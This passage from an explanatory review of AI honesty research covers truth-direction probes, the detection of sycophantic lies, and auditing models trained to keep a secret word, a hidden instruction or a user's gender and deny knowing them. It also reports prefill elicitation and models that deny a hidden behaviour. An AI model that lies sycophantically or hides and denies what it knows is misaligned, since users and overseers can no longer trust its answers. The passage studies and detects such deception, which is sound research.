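Mallen and colleagues' hard questions were often the same kind as the easy ones, but with larger numbers or less familiar cities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made questions harder by adding steps. Their simplest statements place a city in a country. Harder ones negate such a statement, combine two of them, or give the number of cities in a list that are in Germany and the number in Greece. Since all the statements need the same knowledge of geography, a failure on the harder ones can't be due to missing facts. Poulis and colleagues also used arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations.

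Poulis and colleagues found that probes worked well when the model only had to recall facts, but were much less reliable when it had to calculate and keep track of intermediate results. This is a problem for training a reporter on easy questions, although the probes may not always have failed to report something the model knew. The four models had at most about nine billion parameters, and the study compared the probes with the correct answers, not with what the models had worked out. A probe can't find the answer if the model hasn't finished counting by the end of the sentence.

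Their results also complicate the advice to read early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they misclassified nearly every statement containing "not". They had learned a mixture of truth and grammatical form, which became separable only in the middle of the network. Mallen and colleagues' rule would probably have picked the fourth layer or an earlier one. A layer can therefore be too early, and trusted examples don't show where the safe range begins unless they happen to include the right kind of variety.

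Researchers disagree about how well these probes generalize. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one set of questions, such as arithmetic or biology, fail on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for statements in general are more alike in more capable models. If that trend continues, some of the failures seen in small models may disappear in more capable ones.

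Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature in the data. They gave Llama 3.1 pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. Then they picked one of each pair at random and stated in the prompt that a character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, including methods trained on easy labelled questions. Accuracy fell less when the distraction was less prominent. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

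Canavan and colleagues tested methods for judging which statements in a political collection were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also overconfident. When the data mixed maths solutions with claims about what society ought to value, the methods gave both similarly extreme scores, though only the maths had right answers.

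One result was more encouraging because training on very easy questions generalised to a distant and harder problem. A probe trained only on simple "larger than" comparisons scored 0.87 at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, but only 0.67 on the eight-billion-parameter version. The other methods never exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of their unlabelled training examples were safe, a realistic proportion for rare attacks.

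In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether a method worked because they had the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use a method could fail without anyone noticing, since people would want to use it where they have no answers to check against.

### Truth and what people expect to hear

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directly studied the difference between what is true and what the listener believes. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

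The researchers then asked the model science questions, and asked each one again after adding a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting such lies. ARC would worry about this failure most, because the model says what a person already believes and the probe doesn't detect the lie.

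In another test, Ying and colleagues asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted a true statement as the lie, because it goes against what the user expects in this setting. A probe that followed literal truth should therefore have scored close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations close to 1. The ordinary probes again scored about 0.55, so they did not clearly follow either.

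A probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset, so the model contains some direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in all the cases tested. But finding that direction required labelled examples of sycophantic lies. Training the model as a chat assistant seems to have made these lies harder to detect with probes for ordinary truths, which had an AUROC of 0.74 on them before that training and 0.62 afterwards.

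*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes false statements that people of a past era believed. The direction that separates these from statements that were false for that era is almost unrelated to the direction for truth. This suggests that a model can represent what a group of people believed separately from what is true, so a reporter could learn either. The paper also warns that truth probes may instead measure how coherent or likely a statement is.

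### Getting models to reveal what they deny

A model might know something, represent it in terms people share, and still not say it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model with this problem:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never says the word.
- One follows an instruction hidden in code in the prompt, but refuses to reveal it.
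- One answers questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.

A smaller language model acted as an auditor and had to guess the secret. The most effective technique, which needed no access to the audited model's internals, was to write the first words of its reply, such as "My secret is", and let it finish the sentence. With this technique, or by having the audited model write the user's next message, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Nearly every technique failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked noticeably better.

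Reading the model's activations also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations at that moment may reveal little about it. An earlier draft reported much better results for these techniques on the secret word. The models in that draft were trained on such narrow data that it left unnatural traces in their activations, which disappeared once the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. In their first attempt, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the same team also found both approaches effective on a single kind of secret-word model.

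These models withhold the secret only in certain roles and phrasings, so a simple trick can elicit it. ARC's human simulator would complete the sentence "The diamond is" with whatever a person would believe, regardless of role or phrasing.

Experimenters also need to be sure that a model believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* (2026) deals with this by training 13 models that mention a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and then deny it when asked. One of them avoids giving recipes for meat. The written reasoning is evidence of what the model knows, but it makes these cases easier than ones where the knowledge never appears in words. The study did not train any model to escape the lie detectors.

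### Do models use concepts that people lack?

These experiments test whether a reporter gives the true answer when the question is in human terms and somebody already knows the answer. They provide only indirect evidence about ontology mismatch.

Some of that evidence favours the optimists, because a linear probe can be an adequate translator for simple facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for a word, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights, or about one for every two million of the model's parameters. In ARC's counterexample to the simplicity penalty, by contrast, the translator grows larger than a model of human reasoning. The probe can be small because the language model itself reads the statement. The probe only needs to find "true", without a separate rule for "diamond", "Paris" and every other concept.

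But the model may have several versions of "true", and the probe must find the right one. Ying and colleagues found some directions that track one kind of truth and others that track all kinds. When they changed the activations along a specialised direction, the model became more confident in correct answers. Doing the same along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction to produce its answers, even though a probe can read the truth from it. ARC's signs of knowledge require a feature to explain why the output is accurate, so a correlation is not enough. A probe can be good enough for people who only want correct answers even if it hasn't been shown to find what the model knows.

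Pointing a model to the right concept can be hard even when the model has it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. In one test, an invented person preferred any poem that mentioned the sun. The task was only to choose the better poem, and the method did no better than guessing. The model can surely recognize the word "sun", but nothing in the task linked that word to a poem's quality.

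In the same work, the models are far better than people at telling from two blog posts which author is a man and which is a woman. People are bad at finding the answer but understand it, so a superhuman ability doesn't have to produce answers that use superhuman concepts. The clues the model uses could be harder to translate, but people can ask the question without translating them.

Language models are also an unlikely place to find alien concepts, because they learn mainly by predicting what people write. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a better place to look. Teaching a grandmaster one of its concepts would show that people had lacked the concept but could learn it. ARC's worst case involves concepts that people can't learn with reasonable effort, so success in teaching one would be partial evidence against that case.

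Similarities between networks would be weak evidence in the other direction. Two networks that learned from the same human text could represent the world alike for that reason alone. Even if they learned from different data, a high overall similarity might not extend to the few variables that distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one.

A direct test would need a model whose useful variables are unfamiliar and experimenters who know the truth independently. ARC's Game of Life example could provide both. Researchers could train a network to predict the number of live cells in each block, then train a reporter on the objects that observers can identify from those numbers. They could use the full grid to check the reporter's answers about objects that observers can't identify. They could also make the objects larger and more irregular, and see whether training starts to produce the human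 simulator instead of the honest reporter at the point where ARC's argument predicts it will.
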